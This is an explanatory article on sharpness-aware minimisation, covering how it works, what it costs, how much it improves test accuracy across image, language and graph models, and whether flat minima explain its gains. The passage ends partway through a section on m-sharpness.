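# Sharpness-aware minimisation: when it improves test accuracy, and what happens when models overfit without regularisation

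## What does sharpness-aware minimisation do?

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a method for training neural networks. Ordinary training repeatedly adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in the direction that lowers its error on the training data. At each step, SAM first moves the weights a short distance to where the error is higher, finds the direction that lowers the error there, and then moves the original weights in that direction. Over many steps, this favours weights for which the error stays low even if they shift a little. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020) introduced the method in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization* and reported better accuracy on new images across a wide range of image classifiers.

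The size of that improvement depends on the network and the rest of the training recipe. Shin, Lee and colleagues (2023) found in *Critical Influence of Overparameterization on Sharpness-aware Minimization* that the benefit of SAM tends to grow as networks get larger, but stops growing when the recipe lacks standard safeguards against overfitting.

### Training loss, test accuracy and overfitting

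The training loss L(w) is the average error that a network with weights w makes on its training examples. For classification, the error is nearly always cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. Test accuracy is the share of examples not used in training that the network classifies correctly. Training on the test examples would defeat their purpose, so practitioners lower L(w) instead and hope that test accuracy improves too.

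The basic tool is stochastic gradient descent (SGD):

w ← w − η∇L(w)

The gradient ∇L(w) contains the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. "Stochastic" means each step estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. Adam and its variant AdamW also scale the step separately for each weight. SAM can be used with any of these methods, and the one it is used with is called the base optimiser.

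Modern networks are often overparameterised, meaning they have enough weights to fit the whole training set with zero loss. Some of what they fit is then accidental, such as a mislabelled photograph. Overfitting is fitting the training data in a way that makes predictions on new data worse. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* describes the textbook picture, in which the training error keeps falling while the error on unseen examples falls and then rises.

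Early stopping uses that shape. The practitioner holds back some examples as a validation set, checks the network's error on them periodically, and keeps the weights that gave the lowest error instead of the final ones. Real curves are less smooth than the textbook one. In one of Prechelt's examples, the curve has 16 local minima before severe overfitting begins at about epoch 400. The best point is at epoch 205, so stopping at the first rise in error would have been too early.

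Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step:

w ← (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w)

Here λ sets the strength of the weight decay. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, each step shrinks the weights by 0.005%, so a weight that received no gradient would halve in about 14,000 steps. The shrinkage matters because cross-entropy never quite reaches zero. Once a network labels every training example correctly, it can lower the loss further just by making its weights larger and its answers more confident. D'Angelo, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023) point out in *Why Do We Need Weight Decay in Modern Deep Learning?* that without weight decay the weights then grow without bound.

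Regularisation covers measures against overfitting, including early stopping and weight decay. The label is a bit misleading for weight decay, which can help without stopping a network from fitting its training data. When D'Angelo and colleagues trained an image classifier for many epochs, weight decay improved its test error even though the classifier still reached zero training error. They attribute the improvement to a change in the path that training takes.

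### Flat minima before SAM

An overparameterised network has many weight settings with roughly the same low training loss, but their test accuracy can differ widely. SAM is based on the hypothesis that the shape of the loss around a setting helps predict its test accuracy. A small change to the weights barely affects the loss at a flat minimum but raises it steeply at a sharp one.

The idea that flat minima generalise better is much older than SAM. *Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) proposed searching for flat regions, and their *Flat Minima* (1997) gave the full argument. The weights must be specified precisely at a sharp minimum but only roughly at a flat one, so a flat minimum takes fewer bits to describe. By the principle of minimum description length, the simpler description should generalise better to new data.

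Their algorithm, flat minimum search, lowers the training error while enlarging a box around the weights inside which the network's output hardly changes. They tested it on a toy problem with 200 noisy training points, where no method can get below 9.27% error. Ten conventionally trained networks ended between 1.10 and 1.37 percentage points above that floor because they had fitted the outliers. Ten networks trained with flat minimum search from the same starting weights ended at most 0.25 points above it.

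Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) brought the idea back to prominence in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*. They wanted to know why networks trained on large batches do worse on new data. They trained six networks with Adam, once on batches of 256 examples and once on batches holding 10% of the training set, until the loss stopped improving. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, their deeper convolutional network reached over 99% training accuracy both ways, but test accuracy was 63.1% with small batches and 57.8% with large ones.

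Keskar and colleagues measured sharpness by searching a tiny box around the final weights for the highest loss, and expressed the rise as a percentage of one plus the loss at the centre. For that network, sharpness was about 13% after small-batch training and about 422% after large-batch training. Even the sharp minima were steep in only a small share of directions, perhaps 5%, and fairly flat in most others. The gap in test accuracy was not overfitting in Prechelt's sense, because test accuracy never peaked and then declined, and Keskar and colleagues noted that early stopping would not have closed it.

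Sharpness and poor test accuracy were correlated in these experiments, but this does not establish that one caused the other. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) was a reply to Keskar and colleagues. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), it attributed the gap in test accuracy to the small number of weight updates that large batches allow in a fixed number of epochs, and the gap disappeared once the number of updates was adjusted. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Laurent Dinh and colleagues argued that most definitions of flatness cannot be applied directly to explain why deep networks generalise.

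Sharpness here means how fast the training loss rises around the current weights. The usual measure is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives of the loss), which gives the curvature in the most steeply curved direction.

### The objective and the one-step approximation

Ordinary training looks for weights with a low loss. SAM looks for weights whose whole neighbourhood has a low loss:

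min over w of max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε)

The inner part finds the worst loss within distance ρ of the current weights, and the outer part picks weights that make this worst loss small. The distance ρ is the perturbation radius. Adding and subtracting L(w) splits the worst loss into two pieces:

max L(w + ε) = L(w) + [max L(w + ε) − L(w)]

The bracket measures sharpness, so the objective balances low loss against flatness around the weights. Foret and colleagues motivate it with an upper bound on the error on new data. Their full objective also includes a weight decay penalty, λ‖w‖².

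Finding the true worst point would be hopelessly expensive at every step, because a network may have millions of weights and each candidate ε needs a fresh evaluation of the loss. Foret and colleagues replace the loss near w by a straight-line approximation:

L(w + ε) ≈ L(w) + ε·∇L(w)

Only the dot product depends on ε. For a vector of fixed length, a dot product is largest when the vector points the same way as its partner, so the best choice is the gradient rescaled to length ρ:

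ε = ρ∇L(w)/‖∇L(w)‖

What remains is to differentiate L(w + ε) with respect to w. There is a catch, because ε itself depends on w. The chain rule gives two terms:

∇L(w + ε) + (∂ε/∂w)ᵀ∇L(w + ε)

Since ε contains a gradient, its derivative ∂ε/∂w contains the Hessian. This second-order term is the one SAM drops, which amounts to treating ε as a constant. The update is then:

w ← w − η∇L(w + ε)

In practice, one step of SAM goes as follows:

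1. Draw a batch and compute the gradient at the current weights w.
2. Rescale that gradient to length ρ and add it to w.
3. Compute the gradient again, on the same batch, at the shifted weights w + ε.
4. Go back to w and let the base optimiser take its step with the gradient from w + ε.

When the neighbourhood radius ρ is zero, SAM reduces to the base optimiser. Foret and colleagues found ρ = 0.05 to be a good default. When several processors share a batch, each usually computes its own weight perturbation ε from its own slice. Sharpness measured this way is called m-sharpness, where m is the number of examples in each slice.

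Dropping the second-order term saves computation, and it also lowered test error in the one test that Foret and colleagues ran. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) with and without the term. The two versions' updates pointed in nearly the same direction for the first half of training and diverged near the end. Foret and colleagues said the reason for the lower error was unclear. They also tried a more careful search for the worst point, with five ascent steps instead of one, and the CIFAR-10 test error was 2.77% either way.

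SAM computes a gradient at a point shifted from the current weights w, then applies it at w. Chen and Zhou (2026) argue in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that this isn't guaranteed in general to lower the worst loss around w. When they plotted the loss surface during training, the gradient from the shifted point gave a better direction to the highest loss in the neighbourhood than the gradient at w did, so stepping the opposite way moved the weights away from that maximum more directly. The direction was often only roughly right, though, and its accuracy varied a good deal during training.

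### One step by hand

Take a loss with two weights, shaped like a long narrow valley:

L(w) = ½(10w₁² + w₂²)

The curvature is 10 along w₁ and 1 along w₂. Training starts at w = (0.1, 1), with η = 0.05 and ρ = 0.1. The gradient there is (10w₁, w₂) = (1, 1), so SGD moves both weights by the same amount, to (0.05, 0.95).

SAM first moves the weights uphill by ε. The gradient has length √2 ≈ 1.414, so ε = 0.1 × (1, 1)/1.414 ≈ (0.071, 0.071), and the shifted point is about (0.171, 1.071). The gradient there is about (1.71, 1.07). SAM then uses this gradient to update the original weights, which gives (0.1 − 0.05 × 1.71, 1 − 0.05 × 1.07), or about (0.015, 0.946).

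| | Gradient used | New weights | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | (1, 1) | (0.05, 0.95) | 0.464 |
| SAM | (1.71, 1.07) | (0.015, 0.946) | 0.449 |

The two methods nearly agree along w₂, but SAM pushes 71% harder along the sharply curved w₁. On a bowl like this one, the extra push in each direction equals the curvature times the component of ε in that direction. This is 10 × 0.071 along w₁ and 1 × 0.071 along w₂, so the extra push is larger along w₁ because the curvature is higher there.

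In this example, the straight-line approximation comes close to finding the highest loss at distance 0.1. The loss at the shifted point is 0.169 above the starting loss of 0.55, while the loss at the true worst point is about 0.175 above it. Keeping the second-order term would have changed the gradient from (1.71, 1.07) to about (1.93, 1.05), which is somewhat larger and points in nearly the same direction.

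SAM has the lower loss after this step, but close to the bottom of the valley it does worse than SGD. The detour has length ρ however small the gradient gets, so SAM keeps overshooting. With the same settings and w₂ fixed at zero, SAM's w₁ ends up alternating between about +0.033 and −0.033 forever, while SGD's goes to zero. Dai, Ahn and Sra prove in *The Crucial Role of Normalization in Sharpness-Aware Minimization* that, for bowl-shaped losses in general, SAM gets into a neighbourhood of the minimum and stays there.

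This continued movement appears to be useful when there are many minima to choose from. Dai and colleagues study losses of the form ℓ(xy), where ℓ is lowest at zero, so every point on either axis is a minimum. The curvature at a point on the y-axis grows with y², which makes the origin the flattest minimum. Plain gradient descent stops on the y-axis some way from the origin, whereas SAM keeps jittering across the axis and drifts towards the origin. Without the division by ‖∇L(w)‖, SAM's ascent step shrinks with the gradient, and the drift stops early. This two-weight example is much simpler than a real network, but it shows how a rule that only probes the loss a distance ρ away can end up favouring flat minima.

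### What a step costs

Nearly all the computation in training goes into the forward pass through the network and the backward pass (backpropagation), which computes a gradient. SAM needs two gradients per step, one at w to find ε and one at w + ε to make the update, so a step takes about twice as much computation as with SGD. The second gradient can't be started until the first is finished. *Leveraging Extragradient for Effective Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Deep Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements for an object-detection model on a single graphics card. A batch took 0.267 seconds with SGD and 0.552 with SAM, and the number of operations doubled from 8.93 to 17.87 trillion. Peak memory rose by only 2%, because the two gradients are computed one after the other.

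To make the comparison fair, Foret and colleagues let the baseline in their CIFAR experiments train for up to twice as many epochs as SAM and reported the better of the baseline's scores.

Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the computation SAM needs. *Adaptively Sampling-Reusing-Mixing Decomposed Gradients to Speed Up Sharpness Aware Minimization* (2025) describes some of them, including LookSAM, which does the full computation only every fifth step and reuses old gradient information in between, and ESAM, which uses a subset of the weights and training examples. S²-SAM temporarily moves the weights along the previous step's gradient, so it needs only one new gradient per step. In the experiments of *Sparse Layer Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026), it did worse than two-gradient SAM on every fine-tuning task, perhaps because the old gradient was out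 of date. *EMASAM* (2026) moves the weights away from a running average of their past values, and reports the best test accuracy among the methods it compares, with one backpropagation per step.

### The SAM gain

The SAM gain is a model's accuracy when trained with SAM minus its accuracy when trained with the base optimiser, in percentage points. Shin and colleagues measure it on validation data and call it the "generalization benefit".

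The gain is a difference between two trained models, so it can move because SAM got better or because the baseline got worse. Foret and colleagues' results on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, contain a clear case. They trained a ResNet-101, a standard convolutional network, for three different lengths of time:

| Epochs | SGD test error | SAM test error | SAM gain |
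|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.2% | 20.2% | 1.0 points |
| 200 | 20.9% | 19.4% | 1.5 points |
| 400 | 22.3% | 19.0% | 3.3 points |

Between 200 and 400 epochs, SAM's gain over SGD more than doubled. SAM's error fell by 0.4 points, while SGD's rose by 1.4 points because the SGD model had begun to overfit, so more than three quarters of the extra gain came from the baseline getting worse. The 400-epoch SAM model's gain is 1.9 points if the baseline is the 200-epoch SGD model, which is a crude form of early stopping.

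SAM's gain is the test accuracy of a model trained with SAM minus that of one trained with SGD. Early stopping and weight decay affect both models, but may not help them equally. If SGD overfits badly without them and SAM does not, removing them increases the gain. If both overfit to the same extent, both models get worse but the gain stays the same. The gain can also stop growing with model size without disappearing, for example if it stays at one percentage point as models get larger.

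## How much does SAM improve test accuracy, and on which architectures?

On standard image datasets, SAM improves test accuracy by between about 0.1 and 11 percentage points. The gain depends largely on the network and on how much other regularisation its training recipe already includes. Convolutional networks usually gain between a few tenths of a point and three points. Vision transformers and similar networks can gain far more when trained from scratch with light data augmentation. On graph data, such as citation networks, SAM often has no effect or slightly reduces accuracy.

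### Convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides the same small filters across the whole image, so its design assumes that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Foret and colleagues ran their main CIFAR comparison on several such networks, including WideResNet-28-10, which has 28 unusually wide layers. They trained it for 200 epochs, a common length for this network, and ran every condition five times. They chose the learning rate and weight decay by a search with SGD, before adding SAM, and then picked ρ from six values between 0.01 and 0.5, using a tenth of the training images as a validation set.

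They also varied the data augmentation, which randomly changes the training images without changing their correct labels. Basic augmentation flips and shifts the images. Cutout also blanks out a square of each image, and AutoAugment applies combinations of stronger distortions that a search algorithm found to work well.

| Augmentation | CIFAR-10 error, SGD | CIFAR-10 error, SAM | Gain | CIFAR-100 error, SGD | CIFAR-100 error, SAM | Gain |
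|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 3.5% | 2.7% | 0.8 | 18.8% | 16.5% | 2.3 |
| Cutout | 2.6% | 2.3% | 0.3 | 16.9% | 14.9% | 2.0 |
| AutoAugment | 2.3% | 2.1% | 0.2 | 15.8% | 13.6% | 2.2 |

Stronger augmentation shrinks SAM's advantage over SGD on CIFAR-10 but has little effect on it on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the share of SGD's errors that SAM removes falls from 23% to 9% as augmentation gets stronger. With AutoAugment, the gap in test error is 0.2 percentage points, or about 20 of the 10,000 test images, and the 95% confidence interval on each error rate is up to 0.1 points either way. On CIFAR-100, SAM lowers test error by about two points whatever the augmentation, which is 12% to 14% of SGD's errors.

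Other regularisers can replace SAM on CIFAR-100 too. PyramidNet is a deeper convolutional network that overfits badly with basic augmentation, and SAM cut its CIFAR-100 error from 19.7% to 14.6%. Plain SGD with ShakeDrop, a regulariser that randomly disturbs the network's layers during training, reached 14.5%. Adding SAM to ShakeDrop lowered the error only to 13.3%. With both ShakeDrop and AutoAugment, SAM lowered it by only 0.3 points, from 10.6% to 10.3%.

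Foret and colleagues report SAM's error for the plain PyramidNet on CIFAR-10 as 2.7% in their main results but 2.1% in an appendix, apparently with the same ρ of 0.05. SGD's error was 4.0%, so SAM improved accuracy by either 1.3 or 1.9 percentage points.

### Vision transformers and MLP-Mixers

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and processes them as a sequence, much as a language model processes words. Its attention layers let each patch draw information from every other patch. An MLP-Mixer also works on patches, but replaces attention with fully connected layers that alternate between mixing information across patches and within each patch. Neither design has a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images, so both usually need huge datasets or strong augmentation to perform as well.

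Chen, Hsieh and Gong (2021), in *When Vision Transformers Outperform ResNets without Pre-training or Strong Data Augmentations*, tested whether SAM could fill that need. They trained ResNets, ViTs and Mixers from scratch on ImageNet with only basic preprocessing. For the ViTs and Mixers, they tuned the learning rate, weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training) without SAM, then added SAM with the same settings. They repeated the comparison with strong augmentation, which combined random distortions with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels.

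| Network | Weights | Basic: without SAM | Basic: with SAM | Gain | Strong: without SAM | Strong: with SAM | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 78.5% | 79.3% | 0.8 | 78.8% | 78.9% | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 million | 74.6% | 79.9% | 5.3 | 79.6% | 81.5% | 1.9 |
| Mixer-B/16 | 59 million | 66.4% | 77.4% | 11.0 | 76.5% | 78.1% | 1.6 |

("B" stands for the base size and 16 for the width of a patch in pixels.)

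With basic preprocessing, SAM took the ViT from 3.9 points behind the ResNet to 0.6 points ahead. Strong augmentation alone helped the ViT nearly as much, bringing it to 79.6% with one gradient per step instead of SAM's two. The benefits of the two methods largely overlap, though the ViT did best with both. The ResNet did slightly worse with both than with SAM alone.

Chen and colleagues concluded that SAM helps more when an architecture has fewer built-in assumptions about images. They checked this with a hybrid, a transformer that takes its input from a convolutional ResNet-50 instead of raw image patches. SAM raised the base-size hybrid's accuracy by 2.7 points, about half the gain for ViT-B/16.

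SAM also improved accuracy more for networks that had fitted their training images more closely. Without SAM, training loss was 0.86 for the ResNet, 0.65 for the ViT and 0.45 for the Mixer, and the networks with lower training loss were less accurate on new images. SAM raised these losses to 0.90, 0.82 and 0.97, with the largest increase for the Mixer. Three networks are too few to tell whether closeness of fit or built-in assumptions explains the gains. The two explanations may also be the same, since a network with fewer assumptions has more freedom to fit chance patterns in the training set.

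SAM helped the small ViTs more when their patches were smaller, although these models all have 22 or 23 million weights. It added 2.1 points with 32-pixel patches, 3.7 with 16-pixel patches and 5.3 with 8-pixel patches. Smaller patches make the input sequence longer.

The gain from SAM also depends on the base optimiser. Chen and colleagues trained ViT-B/16 for 300 epochs with SGD, which usually does worse than Adam on transformers. Adding SAM raised test accuracy from 71.5% to 79.1%, a gain of 7.6 points. With Adam, the gain was only 5.3 points, but the final accuracy was higher, at 79.9%. A large gain from SAM can therefore reflect a poor choice of base optimiser.

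The gains were larger when there were fewer training images. On a quarter of ImageNet, about 320,000 images, SAM raised the accuracy of ViT-B/16 from 52.4% to 66.8% and Mixer-B/16 from 37.2% to 62.8%, but ResNet-152 only from 68.0% to 70.3%. Strong augmentation helped the ViT less than SAM did, raising its accuracy to 63.2%. Using both gave 65.6%, which was still lower than SAM alone.

SAM helped less when the networks had more training data. Chen and colleagues trained them with SAM on ImageNet-21k, a much larger dataset, and then fine-tuned them (trained them further) on ordinary ImageNet without SAM. The gain was 0.3 points for ResNet-152, 1.4 for ViT-B/16 and 2.3 for Mixer-B/16. They list the smaller benefit on large datasets as a limitation of the method.

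SAM improved accuracy more on corrupted images than on clean ones. On a version of the ImageNet test set with added noise, blur and weather effects, it raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points for ResNet-152, 9.9 for ViT-B/16 and 15.0 for Mixer-B/16.

In adversarial training, a network learns from images with tiny pixel changes chosen to fool it. In this setting, SAM lowered the accuracy of three ResNets on unaltered images by 0.4 to 0.7 points but raised their accuracy under attack by 0.9 to 1.8 points. ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16 improved on both measures.

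### Vision, language and graph tasks

In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, Kaddour, Silva and colleagues (2022) compared SAM on 42 tasks with the usual optimiser for each task and with stochastic weight averaging (SWA), which averages the weights from many points late in training. SWA also tends to end in flat regions, and it adds almost no computation because it needs no extra gradients. The researchers took most settings from earlier papers, used validation data to choose ρ from five values between 0.01 and 0.2, and averaged at least three runs per result.

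On image classification, the results for convolutional networks were similar to those of Foret and colleagues. SAM raised the test accuracy of WideResNet-28-10 by 0.34 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.82 on CIFAR-100, with cutout in both cases. SWA made no difference on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it added 1.62 points, nearly as much as SAM with half the computation, and averaging the weights of a SAM run added 2.24.

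The ViT results look quite different from those of Chen and colleagues. SAM added only 0.07 points to the accuracy of a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 and 0.19 points on CIFAR-100. This network already reached 98.95% on CIFAR-10 without SAM, which is typical of models pre-trained on a much larger dataset, and Chen and colleagues also found small gains after pre-training. The 5.3-point figure therefore applies to a ViT trained from scratch with basic preprocessing, which is an uncommon way to train one.

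On the ten language tasks, SAM's average score was above the baseline on nine, but only four of those gains were more than twice their standard error. The clearest gain was 0.89 points on TriviaQA, a question-answering test. SAM did worst on the twelve graph tasks, where it matched or fell below the baseline on seven. SWA beat the baseline on ten of the twelve.

These are some of the cases where SAM had no effect or made results worse. Each task is scored on its own measure, which is often not accuracy.

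| Task | Network or method | Baseline score | Change with SAM | Change with SWA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Properties of molecules | GIN | 28.10 | −0.33 ± 0.14 | +0.40 |
| Properties of molecules | DeeperGCN | 25.65 | −0.13 ± 0.18 | +1.90 |
| Citations between papers | GraphSAGE | 81.95 | −0.31 ± 0.07 | +1.15 |
| Functions of proteins | DeeperGCN | 85.42 | −0.14 ± 0.05 | +0.11 |
| Functions of proteins | GraphSAGE | 77.79 | −0.02 ± 0.13 | −0.17 |
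| CIFAR-10, learning without labels | MoCo | 89.25 | −0.25 ± 0.06 | −0.03 |
| Sentiment of film reviews | RoBERTa | 94.95 | −0.23 ± 0.40 | −0.30 |

Architecture mattered within a single dataset too. On the citation task, SAM raised the test accuracy of a network called GCN by 1.32 points but lowered GraphSAGE's by 0.31. SWA added 1.15 points to GraphSAGE and nothing to GCN. Both networks learn from the links between papers but combine information from neighbouring papers in different ways.

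Kaddour and colleagues examined one of SAM's failures, the GraphSAGE network on proteins. They compared training and test loss along a straight line between the baseline's weights and SAM's. The weights with the lowest training loss did not have the lowest test loss, so searching for a good region of the training loss could do little to improve results on new data.

They describe flat-minimum methods as having a small downside, with changes ranging from −0.30 to +2.60 points. Their own results include slightly larger drops: −0.33 for SAM on molecules, and −0.46 for SAM and SWA together on a language task about whether one sentence implies another. These drops are still small next to the larger gains, so a practitioner who tries SAM mainly risks wasting the extra computation.

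### What counts as a fair budget?

For the CIFAR results above, Foret and colleagues trained the baseline for both the standard and doubled number of epochs and kept the better score, to offset SAM's extra computation. They report that the longer run helped the networks that normally train for 200 epochs, so the SGD figures for WideResNet-28-10 in the first table probably come from 400-epoch runs. The gains there would look larger against 200-epoch SGD.

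Foret and colleagues did not apply this rule to their ImageNet results, but they trained for several different numbers of epochs, so readers can. The table compares test error after 100 epochs of SAM with test error after 100 and 200 epochs of SGD. Training with SAM for 100 epochs takes about as much computation as training with SGD for 200.

| Network | SAM, 100 epochs | SGD, 100 epochs | SGD, 200 epochs | Gain at equal epochs | Gain at equal computation |
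|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 22.5% | 22.9% | 22.3% | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.2% | 21.2% | 20.9% | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-152 | 19.2% | 20.4% | 20.3% | 1.2 | 1.1 |

For ResNet-50, the gain disappears, and training longer with SGD is slightly better. The deeper networks keep most of their gains because longer training hardly helps SGD. The rule makes no difference to 200 epochs of SAM, since none of the three networks improved with SGD between 200 and 400 epochs. SAM's gains at 200 epochs are 0.9, 1.5 and 1.8 points.

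Shin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at a range of network widths, using 400 epochs for SGD and 200 for SAM. SAM still beat SGD, by a margin that grew as the network widened. However, they argue that this kind of comparison may be unfair to SGD, because the extra epochs can make it overfit, which would lower its accuracy and enlarge the SAM gain.

That objection applies to their own test, which used only the 400-epoch score for SGD, but not to the rule of Foret and colleagues, under which SGD keeps the better of two scores and so cannot lose accuracy by training longer. This rule slightly favours SGD, which gets two chances at a good score. The better-of-two comparison is more useful for choosing a method under a fixed computing budget.

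The vision transformer comparison did not follow this rule. Chen and colleagues trained ViTs with and without SAM for the same number of epochs, so the SAM runs used about twice the computation. The plain ViT already fitted its training images closely, so more epochs might not have closed the five-point gap, but the comparison did not test this.

### Tuning ρ, and what newer variants add

SAM adds one setting, the radius ρ, and its best value varies with architecture, data augmentation and model width. Chen and colleagues used 0.02 or 0.05 for ResNets on ImageNet, but up to 0.2 for ViTs. For ViT-B/16, they used 0.2 with basic preprocessing and 0.05 with strong augmentation. Shin and colleagues found that the best value for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.01 for the narrowest version to 0.2 for the three widest.

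In Foret and colleagues' experiments with the plain PyramidNet on CIFAR-100, SAM reduced the error from SGD's 19.7% to 15.4% with the default neighbourhood size of 0.05, and to 14.6% with the tuned value of 0.2. The default thus gave more than four fifths of the tuned value's improvement over SGD.

When EfficientNet-b7, a convolutional network pre-trained on ImageNet, was fine-tuned on a dataset of car photographs, SAM with the default ρ gave about half the improvement of SAM with a tuned ρ. The error was 5.94% without SAM, 5.57% with the default ρ and 5.18% with the tuned ρ. Tuning ρ made no difference on CIFAR-10 or a dataset of bird photographs.

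Tuned SAM still beats SGD in recent experiments. Chen and Zhou compared the two on three convolutional networks and three datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with smaller images and 200 classes. They also tested their own variant, XSAM, which measures the loss in a range of directions once per epoch and then steps away from the highest loss it finds. The extra measurement adds little time. Training ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 took 2.43 hours with XSAM and 2.40 with SAM.

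| Network | Dataset | SGD | SAM | SAM gain | Extra from XSAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-10 | 93.19% | 93.83% | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 96.15% | 96.59% | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-10 | 96.34% | 96.97% | 0.63 | 0.18 |
| VGG-11 | CIFAR-100 | 71.46% | 74.01% | 2.55 | 0.20 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 78.55% | 80.93% | 2.38 | 0.31 |
| DenseNet-121 | CIFAR-100 | 81.78% | 83.81% | 2.03 | 0.15 |
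| VGG-11 | Tiny-ImageNet | 47.44% | 51.96% | 4.52 | 0.62 |
| ResNet-18 | Tiny-ImageNet | 57.02% | 62.81% | 5.79 | 1.01 |
| DenseNet-121 | Tiny-ImageNet | 61.93% | 66.31% | 4.38 | 0.50 |

The CIFAR gains are close to those reported in 2020. SAM improved test accuracy by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10, two on CIFAR-100 and five on Tiny-ImageNet, and the choice of network mattered much less than the dataset. So convolutional networks can gain as much as a ViT when the task is hard enough.

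These gains probably overstate SAM's advantage a little. Chen and Zhou tuned the learning rate, weight decay and ρ for SAM, then reused the shared settings for the other methods where they could. Tuning SGD separately would probably have raised its scores somewhat. Foret and colleagues had instead tuned for SGD first.

XSAM improved on SAM in all nine cases, but by much less than SAM improved on SGD. It gained 0.18 points over SAM for ResNet-50 on ImageNet (77.22% against 77.04%) and 0.52 points for a very small ViT on CIFAR-100.

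Chen and Zhou also compared variants that climb several smaller steps before measuring the gradient. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, standard SAM scored 80.93% with one step and 80.65% with four. The best competing multi-step variant reached 81.18%, and XSAM with two steps reached 81.44%. All of these scores are at least two points above SGD's 78.55% and within one point of each other.

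## Is flatness the reason SAM helps?

SAM steers training towards flatter minima, but flatness alone does not explain why accuracy improves. A network can reach one of the flattest possible minima and still be wrong on nearly every new example. SAM's gain also depends on how many training examples share one weight perturbation, which the usual argument for flatness does not cover. Across modern networks trained in different ways, sharpness predicts test accuracy poorly.

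### Which minima SAM can settle in

Gradient descent can settle at a minimum only if the curvature there is at most 2/η, where η is the learning rate. For a single weight w with loss ½aw², where a is the curvature, the gradient is aw, so each step multiplies w by 1 − ηa. When ηa is larger than 2, this factor is below −1, and every step carries the weight across the minimum to a point farther away than before.

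The calculation for SAM is easiest if the ascent step is ρ times the gradient, without dividing by the gradient's length. This unnormalised SAM measures the gradient at w + ρaw, where it equals a(1 + ρa)w. Each step then multiplies w by 1 − ηa(1 + ρa), and the weight can settle only if

a(1 + ρa) ≤ 2/η

Shin and colleagues prove that this condition is also necessary for models with many weights trained on random batches, provided the model can fit every training example exactly. In their result, a is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. With η = 0.1, a can be at most 20 for SGD. With ρ = 0.1 as well, a can be at most 10 for SAM, because 10 × (1 + 0.1 × 10) = 20. SGD could therefore stay at a minimum where a is 15, but SAM could not. The theorem also limits how much curvature can vary between training examples, and some of these limits disappear when ρ is zero.

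Practical SAM divides by the gradient's length, and this normalisation kept it drifting towards flatter minima in the two-weight losses of Dai and colleagues. Si and Yun (2023), in *Practical Sharpness-Aware Minimization Cannot Converge All the Way to Optima*, found the same difference between normalised and unnormalised SAM on the loss (uv − 1)². Its minima form the curve uv = 1, and the flattest is at (1, 1). Unnormalised SAM stopped at a nearby point on the curve, much like gradient descent, whereas normalised SAM moved along the curve to (1, 1).

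Normalised SAM bounces back and forth across a minimum, and the bounces are wider when the minimum is sharper. With a single weight, learning rate η, perturbation radius ρ and curvature a, the weight reaches a distance of ηρa/(2 − ηa) on either side of the minimum. When η and ρ are both 0.1, that distance is 0.1 at a curvature of 10 and about 0.005 at a curvature of 1.

Normalised and unnormalised SAM perform about equally well on real networks. In *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 epochs and got a test error of 3.94% with normalised SAM, 4.15% with unnormalised SAM and 4.75% with SGD.

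Deng and Pang (2026), in *On the Implicit Flatness Bias of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, derive a limit for normalised SAM with random batches:

a ≤ ∛(bΓ/(2ρη²))

Here b is the batch size and Γ is an upper bound on the average length of the gradient. With everything else fixed, doubling ρ lowers the limit by 21%, and doubling the learning rate lowers it by 37%. The proof assumes squared loss and weights close to a minimum with zero loss, where a linear approximation of the network holds. It therefore covers only the end of training, and applies only roughly to classifiers trained with cross-entropy.

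To test the prediction, they trained 900 networks on CIFAR-100, covering two architectures, five batch sizes, five learning rates and 18 values of ρ. In all 50 combinations of architecture, batch size and learning rate, a larger ρ correlated with a smaller top eigenvalue, and 49 of the 50 correlations were statistically significant. In a separate comparison on ResNet-18, the top eigenvalue was 290.5 after training with SGD and 166.6 with SAM.

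Their accuracy results fit the flatness explanation less well. Deng and Pang pooled all the settings for each architecture and compared test accuracy with ∛(b/(2ρη²)), the part of the limit that depends on the training settings. The rank correlation was about +0.91 for both architectures, so settings that allow sharper minima tended to have higher accuracy. They report the association without discussing its direction. Some values of ρ in the grid were large enough to hurt accuracy, which may account for the pattern. Either way, increasing ρ can keep flattening the minimum after accuracy has started to fall.

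### The worst case over a few examples

The theory behind SAM uses a single weight perturbation for the whole training set. In practice, SAM computes a separate perturbation for each batch or slice of a batch. This corresponds to m-sharpness, which measures sharpness separately on each group of m examples and averages the results.

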